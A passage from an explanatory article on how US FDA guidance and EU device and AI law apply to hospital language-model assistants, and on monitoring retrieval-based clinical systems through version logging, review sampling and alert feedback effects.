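For less urgent uses, links to retrieved passages would not be enough to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends telling clinicians what data the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, which patients they tested it on, and which inputs are missing for the current patient. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because it doesn't show which variables influenced the recommendation. A hospital using a commercial language model may struggle to provide this information, since vendors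 often disclose little about training data and the model's explanation may not reflect what drove its estimate.

An FDA record for conventional sepsis software shows what regulation as a medical device can involve. The record, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes a random forest that uses up to 22 inputs. The developers trained the model on 2,366 patients and validated it on 746 others from three separate hospital sites.

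The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, and rules specific to generative AI are still at an early stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices on August 18 that covers risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's central idea is to rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In October, Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the agency planned to draft generative AI guidance over the coming year.

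Hospitals that build their own models may eventually get separate rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use.

### How EU law applied in Brussels

Saint-Luc relied on Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which lets health institutions make and use their own devices internally if they meet requirements on safety, performance and quality management. Griot and colleagues put the assistant in class IIa, one of the regulation's middle risk classes. The hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency, but the notification does not show that the agency tested the assistant.

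The FDA's guidance, by contrast, lists patient summaries among the functions that can fall outside the device rules, so the same assistant could face different requirements in the EU and the US. Adding a sepsis alert would also change the assistant's intended purpose, and a hospital couldn't assume that the alert belonged in the same class.

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems start in stages. Griot and colleagues, writing in late 2025, did not yet treat them as fully applicable. Saint-Luc prepared for them by documenting the assistant's purpose and limits, tracking versions, training users and planning for monitoring. Later legislation can move the starting dates, so a hospital should check the current text of the Act before launching a system.

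### Monitoring a system with several moving parts

A retrieval system can change even when its language model stays the same. In the Brussels pilot, the assistant omitted pathology results because the hospital's data interface hadn't indexed them correctly. Saint-Luc tests new models on medical exam questions, which alone would not have revealed this omission, and on internal tasks. Selected clinicians then try the models before release.

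To trace a fault like this, a hospital needs to save the following with each prediction:

| Part | Example of a change | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The vendor updates it under the same name | Exact version, settings, full prompt and reply |
| Retrieval index | A rebuild splits notes into shorter chunks | Index version, last update, query, and the retrieved text with its dates and ranking |
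| Record system | The laboratory renames its creatinine test | Time of the data extract, each value with its source and time, and any expected value that was missing |
| Alert rule | A new recalibration curve | Original and adjusted probability, threshold, and whether staff saw an alert |

The log should include the retrieved text itself, because a doctor may later amend the note it came from. It should also include the clinician's response and the patient's outcome. These contents make the log as sensitive as the patient's record.

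In an invented example, a hospital updates its model, index and record system in the same month, and alerts nearly double. The team can rerun 300 saved cases, changing one part at a time, to see how each update affects the number of alerts.

| Updated part | Patients flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Language model | 33 |
| Index | 48 |
| Record system | 31 |
| All three | 55 |

Most of the increase comes from the index. The changes add a total of 22 flags when made separately and 25 when made together, so three appear only in the combined update. The team should also compare the names of the flagged patients, because the total could stay at 30 while the software flagged different patients. The hospital can make these comparisons only if it can still run the old versions.

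The hospital can detect some faults long before outcomes are known by checking every day how many alerts the system raised, how old the retrieved results were and how often a key value was missing.

To find errors that staff don't report, Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a random sample of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe replies. If a type of error affects 1% of replies, a reviewer needs to check about 300 randomly chosen replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Saint-Luc could do this by checking ten a day for a month. For an error that affects one reply in 1,000, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000.

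Once staff act on the alerts, the outcomes become harder to interpret. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and the alerts prompt treatment that prevents a quarter of the expected events. Thirty patients have the outcome instead of 40, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital then recalibrates it to predict 30%, similar patients could fall below the alert threshold and lose the treatment that was helping them. Recording who received treatment helps, but sicker patients are more likely to get it, which makes treated and untreated patients hard to compare. A more reliable check is to delay the alerts in randomly chosen wards during the rollout and compare outcomes there with those in wards already receiving alerts.
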